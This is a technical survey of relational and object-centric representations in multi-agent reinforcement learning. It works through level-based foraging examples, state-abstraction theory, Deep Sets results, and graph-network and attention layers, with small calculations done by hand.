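# Relational and object-centric representations as a route to generalisation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

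## What do the agents observe, and what counts as generalisation?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. At each step, every agent receives an observation and picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agents receive a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that turns what an agent has observed into an action, and training adjusts the policies to increase the expected sum of rewards. A team that performs well on its training task can still fail when someone adds a teammate, changes the floor plan or swaps some of the objects. Relational and object-centric representations are one proposed remedy. They replace the usual input, one long list of numbers, with entities (agents and objects, each with its own vector of features) and relations (typed links between two entities, such as "left of").

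Most of the work concerns cooperative tasks. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, models these as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes. The model has a set of states, sets of actions and observations for each agent, probabilities for the next state and for what each agent then observes, and a single reward for the whole team. "Partially observable" means that an observation leaves out some of the state. For example, a forager with a short range of view cannot know what lies beyond it. Agent i therefore acts on its history hᵢ of past observations and actions, through a local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), and has no access to the other agents' histories. This restriction makes the problem much harder to solve. A fully observable single-agent problem can be solved in time polynomial in its size, whereas the decentralised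 problem is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential.

Most training happens in a simulator, so the learning algorithm can use everything the simulator holds, including the true state and every agent's observations. After training, each agent acts on its own observations alone. This arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, is the most common in the field. It often uses an actor–critic method, in which the actor is a network that chooses actions and the critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow. Training pushes the actor towards actions with better estimates, and the critic is not used afterwards. A representation that only the critic receives can therefore shape what the actors learn, but the actors do not use it when they choose actions on a changed task.

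### One scene in four forms

Level-based foraging is the most common grid game in this literature. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues released the widely used version in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). Agents and food items, or fruits, each have a level, and a group of agents can collect a fruit only if their levels add up to at least the fruit's level. An agent can stand still, step in one of four directions, or try to load a fruit in a neighbouring cell. A successful load earns a reward equal to the fruit's level divided by the total level of all fruits in the episode, and the agents that took part split this reward in proportion to their levels. Some variants give every agent the same reward instead.

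Utke, Houssineau and Montana (2024), in *Investigating Relational State Abstraction in Collaborative MARL*, run this game on a 10×10 grid with 4 agents and 4 fruits, and leave a tree as an obstacle wherever agents have collected a fruit. In an invented example of that size, where (0, 0) is the lower left cell, there are level-4 fruits at (5, 2), (2, 7), (7, 6) and (8, 1). Agent 1 is at (1, 2) with level 1, agent 2 at (4, 2) with level 2, agent 3 at (8, 5) with level 1 and agent 4 at (5, 8) with level 2. The two level-2 agents can collect a fruit together, and so can any three agents. If agents 2 and 4 collect one, each earns 4 × 2 / (16 × 4) = 0.125.

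The standard input is a flat observation, a vector that lists a triplet (x, y, level) for every fruit and then for every agent. The scene becomes

5, 2, 4, 2, 7, 4, 7, 6, 4, 8, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 4, 2, 2, 8, 5, 1, 5, 8, 2

and nothing in these 24 numbers marks where one entity stops and the next begins. Fruits that agents have collected, and entities out of view, keep their slots: *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) gives the code for them as (−1, −1, 0), which a network must learn to read as "nothing here" and not as a place. More elaborate tasks need longer vectors. In *Fluid-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where agents can create further agents during an episode, the length is 3 × fruits + 6 × agents + 2, or 38 numbers for a scene like this one. Nor is the observation always the only input of fixed length. When all agents share one set of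 network weights, Papoudakis and colleagues add a vector with one slot per agent to tell the network which agent it is steering.

A grid of cell features describes places instead. With one layer for agent levels and one for fruit levels, the scene takes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 numbers, 192 of them zero. In many papers, each agent sees only a window on this grid. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses 5×5 cells centred on the agent, and *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 3×3. A centred window replaces absolute positions with relative ones. Positions in flat observations can be relative too. In the foraging code, the coordinates start from the lower left corner of what the agent can see, so with a limited view they depend on where the agent stands. Whether to use a flat observation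 and whether to use absolute positions are therefore separate choices, and if an experiment changes both at once, we cannot tell which of them mattered.

The object-centric form is a set of eight vectors, one per entity, each holding a type, a level and a position. It carries the same information as the flat observation, but the boundaries between entities are explicit and the order of the vectors has no meaning. Utke and colleagues object to fixed vectors because they impose an artificial order on entities that have none.

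Their own architecture, MARC, builds a relational graph for the critic. The nodes are the eight entities with their types and levels, but without coordinates. Labelled edges encode six spatial relations: left, right, top, bottom, adjacent and aligned. For example, left(a, b) holds if x_a < x_b. The formulas for adjacent and aligned in the paper's appendix seem to have "and" and "or" swapped, since as printed two entities would be aligned only if they shared a cell. The sensible reading is that aligned entities share a row or a column, and adjacent ones are at most one cell apart on both axes. Agent 2 is then to the left of the fruit at (5, 2) and both adjacent to and aligned with it, as loading requires. Agent 3 touches the fruit at (7, 6) only at a corner, so it is adjacent but not aligned and cannot load it.

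This form discards information. Agent 1 could step one cell to the left without changing any edge in the graph. A mapping that treats several states as one is a state abstraction, and using one means assuming that the lost detail does not matter for the task.

| Form | Size in this scene | After a fifth agent joins | After the whole scene moves one cell right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat observation | 24 numbers | 27 numbers | Eight numbers change |
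| Grid of cell features | 200 numbers | 200 numbers | Eight non-zero values move |
| Set of entities | 8 vectors | 9 vectors | One number changes in each vector |
| Relational graph | 8 nodes and their edges | 9 nodes and their edges | Nothing changes |

### Other test beds, and two meanings of "sparse"

Four other environments come up repeatedly. In Wolfpack, a team of predators hunts moving prey on a grid, and at least two must stand next to a prey to capture it. The multi-agent particle environments are small navigation tasks in a continuous plane, where agents typically observe the relative positions of landmarks and of each other. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one army unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent. In Overcooked, players share a cramped kitchen and must divide the work of preparing and serving dishes. A fifth environment,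 the Multi-Robot Warehouse, appears less often but is useful for questions about layout. Its robots fetch requested shelves, deliver them and put them back.

Researchers describe many of these tasks as sparse, which can mean two things. A grid is sparse when few of its cells are occupied, as in the foraging scene, where 92 of 100 are empty. Rewards are sparse when most steps bring none. Papoudakis and colleagues class the rewards in SMAC and the particle environments as dense, those in foraging as sparse, and those in the warehouse as sparser still, because a robot must complete a series of correct actions before it receives any reward. Sparse rewards can severely hinder learning. On the 11×11 foraging tasks in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), every method but the paper's own finished with zero reward.

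Mostly empty grids and rare rewards often occur together, as they do in the warehouse, but Wolfpack shows that one can occur without the other. The original game rewards predators for getting close to the prey. Utke and colleagues removed that reward, which made rewards rare but left the grid as empty as before. Evidence that lists of entities spare a network the work of processing empty cells therefore does not show that structure lets agents learn from very few successes, or vice versa.

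### What may change after training

The mildest change is to put the same entities in new positions. Foraging places food at random, so teams already face this change during training. SMAC, for years the field's most popular benchmark, used fixed starting positions and unit types. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of this by training policies that observed only the agent's identity and the current time step, and so could only replay a schedule of actions. These policies matched ones with normal observations on several maps, and on all but four maps at least one of the two algorithms tested learned a good policy this way. High scores on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence of any kind of generalisation. The revised benchmark randomises starting positions and team compositions in each episode.

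Changing the number of entities is harder. Utke and colleagues trained a team with 4 agents and 4 fruits, then tested it with 6 fruits, with 3 agents and with 5 agents. The length of a flat observation changes in all these cases. In SMAC the list of possible actions changes too, because agents choose individual units as targets. The difficulty of the task also changes. A fifth agent makes collecting easier, while two more fruits make it harder to finish in the same number of steps. A raw score after such a change therefore reflects both how well the policy copes with the change and how difficult the new task is. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) similarly warn that the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training performance, can be zero simply because the test was easier. It is better to compare the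 score with that of a team trained directly on the changed task.

Agents may also meet known types in a new combination, such as two healers and one fighter after training with one healer and two fighters. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2022) uses "combinatorial generalization" for changes in agents' abilities, team make-up and team size. The paper gives each agent a vector of capabilities and assumes that rewards and transitions depend on these linearly. If a substitute differs from the agent it replaces by at most ε in every capability, the best value the team can reach changes by at most a constant times a·ε, where a is the replaced agent's influence on the outcome. A policy that was optimal for the old team has a similar guarantee, with twice the bound. These results suggest that small substitutions do limited harm, but deep reinforcement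 learning rarely finds an optimal policy, and the bound does not depend on how a network represents the team.

New layouts may have larger grids, or walls and shelves in different places. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trains foragers on 8×8 grids and tests them on larger ones with more food. Some of its test tasks also subtract 0.1 from the reward for every failed attempt to load food. This penalty does not change how the scene looks, so agents could not detect it from any description of entities and relations.

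Unfamiliar partners pose the same difficulty. A teammate may follow conventions that the rest of the team never learned, even when the positions, numbers and types are all familiar, and only its actions over time reveal this. *Dreaming Of Others* (2026) proposes Overcooked as the main test of this case.

### Zero-shot performance and faster learning

Kirk and colleagues define zero-shot generalisation strictly, as performance in environments that differ from those in training, with no further training in them and no data from them. Their survey covers only single agents. In *Task Generalisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer (2022) complained that generalisation had no clear definition for teams, and his own warehouse experiment shows why one is needed. He trained robots in small warehouses for 50 million steps and then placed them in a larger one with a different layout.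 None could deliver more than a few shelves, and robots got stuck. He then trained them in the larger warehouse for another 50 million steps, and after about 20 million of these they earned significantly higher returns than robots that had trained only there. The robots failed at zero-shot generalisation, but their earlier training gave them a head start on new learning, and "generalises" could refer to either ability.

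*Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Hady and colleagues, 2025) classifies adaptation by what the policy may use after conditions change. In zero-shot reuse, the policy keeps its weights fixed and gets no data from the new task. Context conditioning also keeps the weights fixed, but the policy can use information about the task or its partners while it acts. Fine-tuning allows further weight updates, and full retraining is no evidence that the old policy was adaptable. Papers do not always distinguish these levels. *MetaMind* (2026) replaces one member of a trained team with an agent from another training run, fine-tunes part of its model on a few interactions, and reports a 2.4-fold average improvement over a competing method under the heading "Multi-Agent Generalization". Under Hu and colleagues' scheme, this result measures how efficiently the agents adapt. *Dreaming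 Of Others* plans to score the first encounter with a new partner separately from the improvement after a few interactions.

Sample efficiency, the number of steps a team needs to learn its original task, is often presented alongside generalisation as a benefit of the same architecture, but it involves no change of task. Improving one can harm the other, because an abstraction may speed up learning by dropping details that the training task does not require but a changed task may.

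## Why should entities and relations generalise better than a flat observation?

The argument rests on reuse. In level-based foraging, the rule for collecting a fruit is the same for every fruit, every group of agents and every part of the grid. Let g(i, j) be agent j's level if it is loading fruit i, and 0 otherwise. The agents collect fruit i when

Σⱼ g(i, j) ≥ levelᵢ

A learner that has worked out g can apply it to all 16 fruit-agent pairs in the example scene. If a fifth agent joins, the same g applies to all 20 pairs.

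A network that reads a flat observation processes the first fruit's coordinates through one set of weights and the second fruit's through another, so what it learns about the first does not automatically apply to the second. When one function handles every pair of entities, each step of the game supplies 16 examples of how that function should behave, although examples from the same step are far from independent. The hope is that the learner then needs less experience and also responds sensibly to new combinations of familiar parts.

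### From logic to graph networks

This idea predates deep learning. *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Džeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001) studies an agent in the blocks world, a toy planning problem about stacking blocks. The agent did not know in advance what its actions would do. Structural descriptions let it abstract from the particular goal and apply what it had already learned to more complex situations. Policies of this kind refer to objects through variables, so a rule can cover any block with nothing on top of it.

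In *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs*, Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003) wanted plans that would work in a new but similar environment with little or no replanning. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is like the model in the previous section but has a single decision-maker who observes the full state. The relational version describes a family of environments through classes of objects and attaches values to the classes, so adding another soldier of a known class requires no new value function. In the war game FreeCraft, their plans carried over to larger battles. Utke and colleagues trace relational learning among several agents to Croonenborghs and colleagues in 2006. In 2008, Diuk, Cohen and Littman proposed object-oriented MDPs, in which a state is a collection of objects with attributes. Much of the early work relied on first-order logic, and people had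 to design the features by hand.

Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, restated the case for neural networks. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another independently of the data, and a relational inductive bias constrains how entities may interact during learning. They illustrate the difference between single entities and pairs with a solar system. To find its centre of mass, a network can process each planet with the same function and average the results. To predict where each planet will be next, it must also consider pairs:

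xᵢ′ = f(xᵢ, Σⱼ g(xᵢ, xⱼ))

Here g could compute the pull of planet j on planet i, and f the resulting movement. The foraging rule has the same form, where f compares the sum with the fruit's level. If the system includes moons, we can leave out pairs of moons that orbit different planets. The sum then runs only over the neighbours of i in a graph, where a missing edge means we assume that two entities do not affect each other directly.

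Because a graph network reuses f and g at every node and edge, it can process graphs of any size. Battaglia and colleagues call this a form of combinatorial generalisation. They note that ordinary components also have relational biases. A fully connected layer reuses nothing, while a convolutional layer applies one local rule at every place in a grid. A convolutional network that reads a grid of cell features therefore already has some of the advantage claimed for relational graphs, which makes it a harder baseline to beat than a network that reads a flat vector. Their paper is largely a position paper. They also warn that a bias that does not match the problem can hurt performance by constraining the learner too much.

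### How many flat descriptions does one situation have?

In the foraging scene, each agent's observation lists the agent itself, 3 teammates and 4 fruits. The teammates can appear in 3! = 6 orders and the fruits in 4! = 24, which makes 6 × 24 = 144 lists of the same entities. If the whole configuration fills a 4×4 block, it can sit in 7 × 7 = 49 places on a 10×10 grid. One relational situation therefore has up to 144 × 49 = 7,056 flat descriptions. A function that ignores the order of the entities (permutation invariance) and the position of the whole scene (translation invariance) gives the same output for all of them.

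Battaglia and colleagues make the same point about order, noting that a standard network could, in the worst case, treat each of the n! orderings of n planets as a fundamentally different input. But a network trained on nearby scenes may well respond correctly when a scene shifts by one cell, because the coordinates change only slightly. Reordering the list can change the vector much more.

The figure also holds only if all 7,056 descriptions occur and all require the same response. The example scene spans 8×8 cells, so it fits in only 9 places. If the simulator always lists fruits row by row, only one of their 24 orders ever appears. If every agent has its own slot and keeps its level throughout training, agent 1's teammates have levels 2, 1 and 2, and only the two level-2 agents can swap places without changing the situation. That leaves 2 × 1 × 9 = 18 descriptions. Even that swap changes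 the situation if the two agents have learned different habits. The right response may also differ near the edge of the grid, where an agent may have no room to walk around a fruit, and 24 of the 49 placements of a 4×4 block touch the edge. Interior walls would rule out more placements.

A design can remove either factor without the other. Measuring positions from the observing agent removes the factor of 49, even in a flat vector, and representing the observation as a set of entities removes the factor of 144, even if the coordinates are absolute. MARC's relational graph removes both.

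The difference is larger when the number of entities changes, a case the count does not cover. A network built for 24 inputs cannot accept 27, whereas a function applied to pairs of entities can handle any number of pairs. Its outputs may still be wrong, and networks built from such functions often fail when the number of entities differs from training.

### Which states may a learner treat as one?

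Merging thousands of descriptions helps only if they are alike in relevant ways. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates results from their 2006 classification of state abstractions by what the merged states must have in common. An action value is the expected return from taking an action and then following some policy. Q-learning estimates the optimal action values from experience.

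| Merged states share | Does planning with merged states find an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Action values under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Optimal action values | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but the estimates may never settle unless the agent explores with a fixed policy |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

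After the kind of merger in the last row, a policy that is optimal in the original problem still exists, but the agent may not find it. Suppose an agent has time to collect one fruit, and can choose between a level-1 fruit two steps away and a level-4 fruit three steps away. Next to either fruit, the best action is to load. If an abstraction merges these two situations, the merged state has a single value, so the agent walks to the nearer fruit. Walsh and colleagues give an example of a grid world whose states have four variables: X, Y, a colour and a counter. Preserving the optimal action values requires X, Y and colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires X and Y, and preserving the best action alone requires only X. Planning with X alone gives suboptimal policies in new versions of the world.

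They add that methods that search directly for a policy may still work when states are merged this way. In actor–critic methods, the critic estimates values, so a graph used in the critic, as in Utke and colleagues' MARC, should keep states with different values apart. The actor might work with a coarser description.

A stricter condition comes from the theory of MDP homomorphisms, which Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, developed into a general framework. A homomorphism maps states by a function σ, and actions by a function α that may depend on the state. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, state its two requirements:

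R̄(σ(s), α_s(a)) = R(s, a)

T̄(σ(s′) | σ(s), α_s(a)) = Σ T(s″ | s, a), summed over all s″ with σ(s″) = σ(s′)

States can be merged only if matching actions in them earn the same reward and lead to each merged state with the same probability. An optimal policy for the smaller, merged problem then gives an optimal policy for the original. Actions have to be matched because some symmetries change what an action means. When a pole balanced on a cart falls to the left, the correct response is the mirror image of the response to a fall to the right. Networks with such symmetries built in learned faster than unstructured ones on the pole task, a grid world and the video game Pong. These results concern learning speed on an unchanged task.

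Symmetries are harder to exploit in teams, because a symmetry of the joint state can match what one agent sees with what another would see, and using it directly would require a central controller. In *Multi-Agent MDP Homomorphic Networks*, van der Pol, van Hoof and colleagues (2021) break these symmetries down into local transformations, so that each agent can still act on local information. Their networks also needed less data than networks without the symmetry constraint.

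In foraging, reordering the entities satisfies these requirements exactly if the agents are interchangeable. Shifting the scene satisfies them except near the borders, where a move may have no effect. MARC's graph violates them even in the middle of the grid. As the previous section noted, agent 1 can step left from (1, 2) to (0, 2) without changing the graph. One step right from (1, 2) aligns the agent with the fruit at (2, 7) and changes the graph, but no single move from (0, 2) does this. The graph omits distance as well as absolute position. Utke and colleagues present their assumption as one about relative positions, but "three cells to the right" is also a relative position, and the graph cannot represent it. No theorem about exact abstraction shows that this loss is harmless, though it may be in practice. Utke and colleagues expect the loss to be greater in continuous spaces, where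 small movements can change the best action.

To generalise, an abstraction must merge only states that can still be treated as the same in the changed task. Walsh and colleagues use an algorithm that solves several training tasks and keeps every variable that mattered in any of them. They acknowledge that its guarantees require many training tasks, and that with few tasks, or an unusual target, it may discard a variable that the target needs. They transfer the abstraction but let the agent learn new values, because values depend heavily on the size of the problem. In a zero-shot test, a trained critic that moves from four fruits to six cannot relearn its values.

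### What the theorems guarantee

The best-known formal result concerns what a network can represent. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, proved that a function of a set X ignores the order of its elements if and only if it has the form

ρ(Σ φ(x)), summed over all x in X

for suitable functions φ and ρ. Processing each entity with the same φ, adding up the results and passing the total to ρ therefore costs nothing in principle: every order-independent function remains available. The proof covers sets of varying size when the possible elements are countable, as they are for levels and cells on a grid. For real-valued elements, such as positions in a continuous plane, the authors could prove it only for sets of a fixed size.

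A layer that treats entities symmetrically must share weights between them. Suppose a layer takes and returns one number per entity. It is permutation equivariant if reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way. With eight entities, an unconstrained layer has 64 weights. Zaheer and colleagues showed that the weights of an equivariant layer can take only two distinct values, one for an entity's effect on itself and one for its effect on any other. This holds for any number of entities.

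In one Deep Sets experiment, networks learned to add up sets of at most 10 digits and were then tested on sets of up to 100. The Deep Sets network did much better than two recurrent networks, which read the digits in sequence. The test strongly favoured it, since it has a sum built in. Even so, errors accumulated when the digits were images. If each digit has a 1% chance of being misread, a set of 50 has about a 40% chance of at least one mistake, which is close to the observed error rate.

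The theorem also leaves open how wide the network must be. Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, point out that some of the original proofs use wildly discontinuous functions that no real network can compute. With continuous functions, the vector that holds the sum needs at least as many dimensions as the set has elements. With even one dimension too few, the network's worst-case error on some functions is no better than if it always output zero. So a width that is enough for eight entities may not be enough for twelve, although simple functions such as a total need only one dimension. The argument is harder when each entity has several features, but *Polynomial Width is Sufficient for Set Representation with High-dimensional Features* (2023) proves that a polynomial number of dimensions is enough.

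A function that can be represented is not necessarily easy to learn. Wagstaff and colleagues use the example of judging whether ingredients go together. φ processes each ingredient separately, so ρ must work out from the sum that garlic clashes with vanilla. *Relational Reasoning via Set Transformers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) quantifies this difficulty for self-attention, in which every entity draws on all the others with learned weights. If φ and ρ each have a single hidden layer, matching a simple self-attention function takes a width that grows exponentially with the number of features per entity. This is compatible with the polynomial result, which limits the size of the sum but not the complexity of φ and ρ.

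Zhang and colleagues then asked how much data a team needs when it can learn only from a fixed set of recorded transitions. They assume that rewards and transitions stay the same when agents trade places, and prove that an optimal policy with the same symmetry then exists. They also assume that the networks can closely approximate the required functions and that the data sufficiently cover what an optimal team would do. Their first algorithm estimates action values with a set transformer, which is built from self-attention layers. They bound how far the learned policy can fall short of an optimal one. With n recorded transitions, the part of this bound due to limited data shrinks roughly as 1/√n. It does not depend on the number of agents, N, because the transformer reuses its parameters across agents, so their number does not grow with N. A second algorithm, which learns a model of the environment,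 has a bound that grows only as √(log N).

The bound also depends on how well the data cover optimal behaviour and how many distinct policies the learner considers, and both may grow with the team. More importantly, the theorem assumes the same number of agents, N, in training and in use. It suggests that a team of 30 need not require vastly more data than a team of 3, but it does not show that a policy trained with 3 agents will work with 30.

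Mahajan and colleagues compare teams of different sizes, using the capability vectors and linear assumption described in the previous section. When an agent joins, their bound on the change in the best achievable value is proportional to the newcomer's influence and to the distance between its capabilities and the weighted average of the existing team's. A newcomer that exactly matches the average would therefore not change that value. The linear assumption rules out thresholds, so the bound fails in level-based foraging, where two level-1 agents can never collect a level-3 fruit but three can.

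The constants are also large. For example, one agent might be replaced in a team of four with equal influence, with two capabilities and a discount factor of 0.99 (each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 1%). The bound then exceeds the team's entire achievable value if either capability differs between the old and new agents by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's experiment used a simpler game in which agents differ in how much they benefit from each type of fruit. The measured gaps stayed within the bounds and in some cases came close to them.

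These bounds hold for any learning algorithm, so they don't show whether entity vectors help a network. The paper's other experiments provide more direct evidence, because they gave agents explicit descriptions of their teammates' capabilities. In a predator–prey game, the descriptions improved performance with new combinations of familiar agents, but made it slightly worse when the new teams also included unfamiliar types of agent. In StarCraft, they helped when units differed in accuracy or health, but gave little advantage with new mixtures of unit types, where the descriptions identified each type only by a code.

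## How does a neural network compute over entities and relations?

An encoder first turns each entity's features into a vector. The network then passes messages between entities, so that each vector also reflects the entities around it. Next, it either pools the vectors into one or keeps them separate, and a few final layers turn the result into action probabilities or value estimates.

Entities of the same type usually share an encoder. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. Their network uses one function to encode every box, but encodes the observing agent separately from the other agents, because a network that treated all agents alike could not distinguish the one it controlled from the rest.

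Battaglia and colleagues give a general form for the exchange of messages. A graph has a vector hᵢ for each entity i, a vector eₖ for each edge k, and a vector u for the scene as a whole, which might hold the time remaining. Edge k runs from a sender s to a receiver r. One round of updates is

e′ₖ = φᵉ(eₖ, h_r, h_s, u)

h′ᵢ = φʰ(hᵢ, ρ(all e′ₖ arriving at i), u)

u′ = φᵘ(u, ρ(all e′ₖ), ρ(all h′ᵢ))

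Primes mark updated values, and each φ is a learned function. Each ρ combines any number of vectors into one and, like a sum, must give the same result regardless of their order. In the foraging rule from the previous section, φᵉ replaces g and φʰ replaces f, while φᵘ could count the fruits about to be collected. Many designs use only some of these parts. For example, a Deep Sets network omits the edges and computes the scene vector directly from the entities.

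### A relational update by hand

The relational graph convolutional network, or R-GCN, comes from work on knowledge bases, which store facts such as where a dancer trained. Schlichtkrull, van den Berg and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling Relational Data with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave each type of relation its own weights:

h′ᵢ = σ(W₀hᵢ + Σᵣ Σⱼ (1/cᵢᵣ) Wᵣhⱼ)

The outer sum runs over relation types r, and the inner sum over the entities j that have relation r to entity i. Wᵣ is the weight matrix for relation r, and W₀ is the matrix for the entity's own vector. The normaliser cᵢᵣ is usually the number of entities in the inner sum, which turns that sum into an average. σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This formula is a special case of the general form in which the message Wᵣhⱼ depends on the sender and the type of edge but not on the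 receiver, ρ averages within each relation and adds across relations, and there is no scene vector.

Suppose each entity's vector is a single number. An agent with feature 1 has a teammate (1) and a fruit (2) to its right, the self-weight is 1, and the weight for "right" is 0.5. The agent's new value is

1 + 0.5 × (1 + 2)/2 = 1.75

ReLU leaves this unchanged because it is positive. If a second fruit appears on the right, the same two weights give

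1 + 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 2)/3 ≈ 1.83

Listing the fruit before the teammate does not change the result, since (2 + 1)/2 equals (1 + 2)/2. Shifting the whole scene does not change it either. If the agent, teammate and fruit have x-coordinates 1, 4 and 5, moving them all one cell to the right gives 2, 5 and 6, and the teammate and fruit are still to the right of the agent. Utke and colleagues prove this for their relation rules in general, since adding the same number to both sides of x_a < x_b does not affect whether it holds. The invariance to shifts comes from these rules and from leaving coordinates out of the entity vectors, so an R-GCN that received x-coordinates as features would not have it.

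Jiang, Minervini and colleagues (2021), in *Grid-to-Graph*, offer a useful way to compare this layer with more familiar ones. Without σ, each of these layers computes

yₐ = Σ_b A_ab x_b

where x_b is the input vector of entity b, yₐ is the output vector of entity a, and the matrix A_ab determines what passes from b to a. For eight entities, an ordinary dense layer learns all 64 such matrices separately, and the Deep Sets layer only two. A convolution uses one for each relative position within its window. In an R-GCN, A_ab is the sum of the matrices for whichever relations hold between the two entities, each divided by its normaliser. With its six relations, MARC builds all 64 from seven learned matrices. The edges therefore decide which weights apply to which pair.

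The number of weights grows with the number of relation types. This was a serious problem for Schlichtkrull and colleagues, who used one dataset with 1,345 types. They reduced the number of weights by building each relation's matrix from a smaller set of shared matrices. The growth hardly matters with six spatial relations.

### Learned weights instead of given relations

An R-GCN gives every neighbour under the same relation equal weight. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested their R-GCN on four entity-classification datasets, where it beat earlier methods on two and trailed on the other two. They suspected that the fixed normaliser was partly responsible for the weaker results, and suggested replacing it with weights that depend on the data.

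Self-attention works this way. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to the entities in a scene. Three learned matrices turn each entity's vector into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. (This "value" is just a vector to pass on, and has nothing to do with expected reward.) Entity i then receives

aᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

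Here d is the length of the key vectors, and both sums run over all entities, including i. The score qᵢ·kⱼ is high when the query of i matches the key of j, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. The network applies several sets of matrices, called heads, in parallel. It joins their outputs, passes them through a small network and adds the result to the entity's old vector. In Battaglia and colleagues' terms, φᵉ produces a score and a value for each pair, and ρ takes the weighted average. They compare heads to types of edge, although here training determines what each type means.

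In the hand-worked scene, suppose the scaled scores are 0 for the agent itself, 0 for the teammate and 0.69 for the fruit. Since exp(0.69) is about 2, the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the values equal the features, the agent receives 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5. Adding a second identical fruit changes the weights to 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, and the result to about 1.67. The teammate's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/6 although nothing about the teammate has changed.

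In plain self-attention, reordering the entities does not change the information each one receives. Moving them all by the same amount may change it, because plain self-attention has no labelled edges and gets positions only from the entities' features. If those features contain absolute coordinates, the move changes the queries, keys and values.

Utke and colleagues also tried a hybrid called R-GAT, which keeps the labelled edges but learns how much weight to give each one. It performed indistinguishably from the R-GCN. They compared the two on a small pick-and-place task, in which one agent picks up boxes and passes them to another for delivery. With only two agents and two boxes, there may have been little for attention to select. They also trained each version only twice.

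### What sums, means and maxima hide

The choice of ρ matters both when the network combines the messages arriving at an entity and when it pools all entities into one vector. The table below applies three common choices to the levels of the agents next to a fruit.

| Levels of the agents | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 1.33 | 2 |

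If the fruit has level 4, two level-2 agents can collect it but one cannot. The mean and maximum levels are the same in both cases, while the sum gives the right answer. However, the sum is the same for the last three teams, and only the maximum distinguishes two level-2 agents from a level-1 agent paired with a level-3 agent. *Breaking the Expressive Bottlenecks of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls the mean, maximum and sum incomparable because each distinguishes some collections that the others do not.

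*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) nevertheless ranks the sum first, the mean second and the maximum last. The two papers are consistent, because the ranking assumes that a suitable function transforms each entity before pooling. If that function gives every level its own slot, the sum counts the agents at each level, the mean gives their proportions, and the maximum records only which levels are present. All four rows then have different sums. The function has to be nonlinear. An R-GCN layer given raw levels would multiply them by a matrix and average them, so it would treat levels 2 and 2 like levels 1 and 3. The ranking also assumes countable features, such as levels and grid cells. For continuous features, *Stochastic Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) notes that no single aggregator can tell all collections apart.

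MARC pools the entity vectors by taking the maximum of each feature across entities. If two fruits have identical vectors, the pooled vector is the same as if there were only one. This should be rare in foraging, because fruits in different places usually have different edges. Pooling can also lose which features belong to the same entity, because the maximum for each feature can come from a different one. For example, if one feature marks "next to an agent" and another marks "level 4", then a level-1 fruit beside an agent and a distant level-4 fruit can together produce the same two entries as a single level-4 fruit beside an agent.

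The maximum can still be a sensible choice. A sum grows with the number of entities and may become larger than any value the later layers received in training, while a maximum stays within the range of the individual vectors. Jiang and colleagues compared max-pooling with joining all the vectors end to end in five miniature Atari games. The joined version was a convolutional network with 876,000 parameters, against 149,000 for their full relational network. A relational network with only local edges, which computes almost the same thing as a convolution and then applies max-pooling, did better than the convolutional network in Breakout, worse in Space Invaders and about the same in the other three. So a pooling layer does not reliably improve performance by itself, though it does reduce the number of parameters.

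A network can also skip pooling and produce one output per entity. This keeps the network permutation equivariant and suits actions that target a particular entity, such as attacking one enemy unit.

### Unseen entities and indirect relations

An agent with limited vision should not receive messages from entities it cannot see. The designer can remove those entities' edges to the agent in a graph, or mask them in self-attention by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In hide-and-seek, the policy masks entities that are behind an obstacle or outside a 135-degree cone in front of the agent.

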